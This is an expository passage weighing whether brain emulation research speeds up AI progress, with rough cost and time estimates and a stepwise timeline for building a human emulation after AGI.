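Critics who consider emulation research harmful on balance share this worry. They expect researchers to understand some parts of the brain long before others, because brain areas, cell types and chemical signals differ greatly in how easy they are to study. AI developers can use training to fill the gaps in that understanding, while neuroscientists who want a faithful copy must fill them with biology. For example, someone could take a partial emulation of a mouse brain, enlarge its cortex and train the result until it did something useful.

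On the other side is an estimate by the essayist who priced an hour of emulated thought at $8,000 to $40,000. It gives the effect of spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI. If neuroscience contributes 3% of future AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends in a year on the relevant neuroscience, then AI advances by

0.03 × 0.07 years = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days

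The answer ranges from 0.2 to 4 days with other plausible inputs. It doesn't depend on the length of time until AGI, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more progress to contribute to but also makes $100 million a smaller share of the total spent.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether to rely on an average. The calculation assumes that a dollar spent on emulation advances AI as much as the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. The critics think emulation projects deliberately look for whatever makes brains intelligent, so one of them could find something far more valuable than the average result. If a $100 million project had even a 1% chance of a discovery that advanced AI by five years, the expected effect would be 18 days, more than 20 times the estimate. Nobody has good evidence for the 1% figure, and the weak influence of neuroscience on recent AI suggests it may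 be too high.

One researcher who largely agrees with the critics makes an exception for connectomes. A wiring diagram may help show what an animal knows but not how it learns, and language models are already very good at using existing knowledge. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so a complete map might add little that AI developers could use. Work on update rules is riskier on this view, because it looks directly for how the brain learns.

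Brain research would speed up AI substantially only if it uncovered a method that works outside the brain, that AI developers lack, and that they would not soon have found themselves. The last condition gets harder to meet as AI systems do more of the research on AI.

### Emulation after AGI

Influence in the other direction, from AGI to emulation, is much more plausible. Many copies of an AGI could work at once to trace neurons, design experiments and write simulation software. Sandberg's model leaves out this effect, so his dates best describe a world in which AI does not transform research.

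AGI would still have to wait for chemistry and cells. The same essay estimates that emulation would take at least about a year after AGI arrived, because several slow steps depend on one another:

1. Researchers grow neurons in dishes to learn the update rules. The cells take one to three months to mature before the experiments can begin.
2. They scan and emulate mouse brains to find out whether they have collected the right information. An optimistic cycle of building and testing takes two months, and they would probably need several.
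3. They cut a human brain into about 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide. Every cube spends four to five days in gels, water, stains and a microscope. About 16,000 fast microscopes of a type that does not yet exist could finish in a year, and four times as many could finish in three months.
4. They run the emulation and check that it behaves like a person, including over long periods.

If everything worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment, the process might take six months, though it would more likely take over a year. The last step alone could take much of that time, since even at five times human speed an emulation needs 73 days to live through a subjective year. Testing the methods on monkeys first would add more time.

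Early funding would not shorten this wait much. The essay's rough estimate is that all the emulation research done before AGI would save between half a month and three months, depending on how many years remain before AGI. AGI could quickly redo most of the intellectual work, and earlier theory would not reduce the time neurons take to mature.

The estimate assumes that AGI is good at biology as well as software, that people can still direct it, and that they want an emulation enough to build the laboratories. The last assumption is uncertain because the main remaining customers would probably be people hoping to survive as uploads. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s and those customers had enough money, human emulation could follow within the same decade, about 30 years before Sandberg's median.

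Emulation could come first if governments halted the development of other AI for long enough. The halt would have to last more than 20 years on Schons's optimistic schedule. It would also have to cover AI built from partial brain models, or emulation research could become a way around it.
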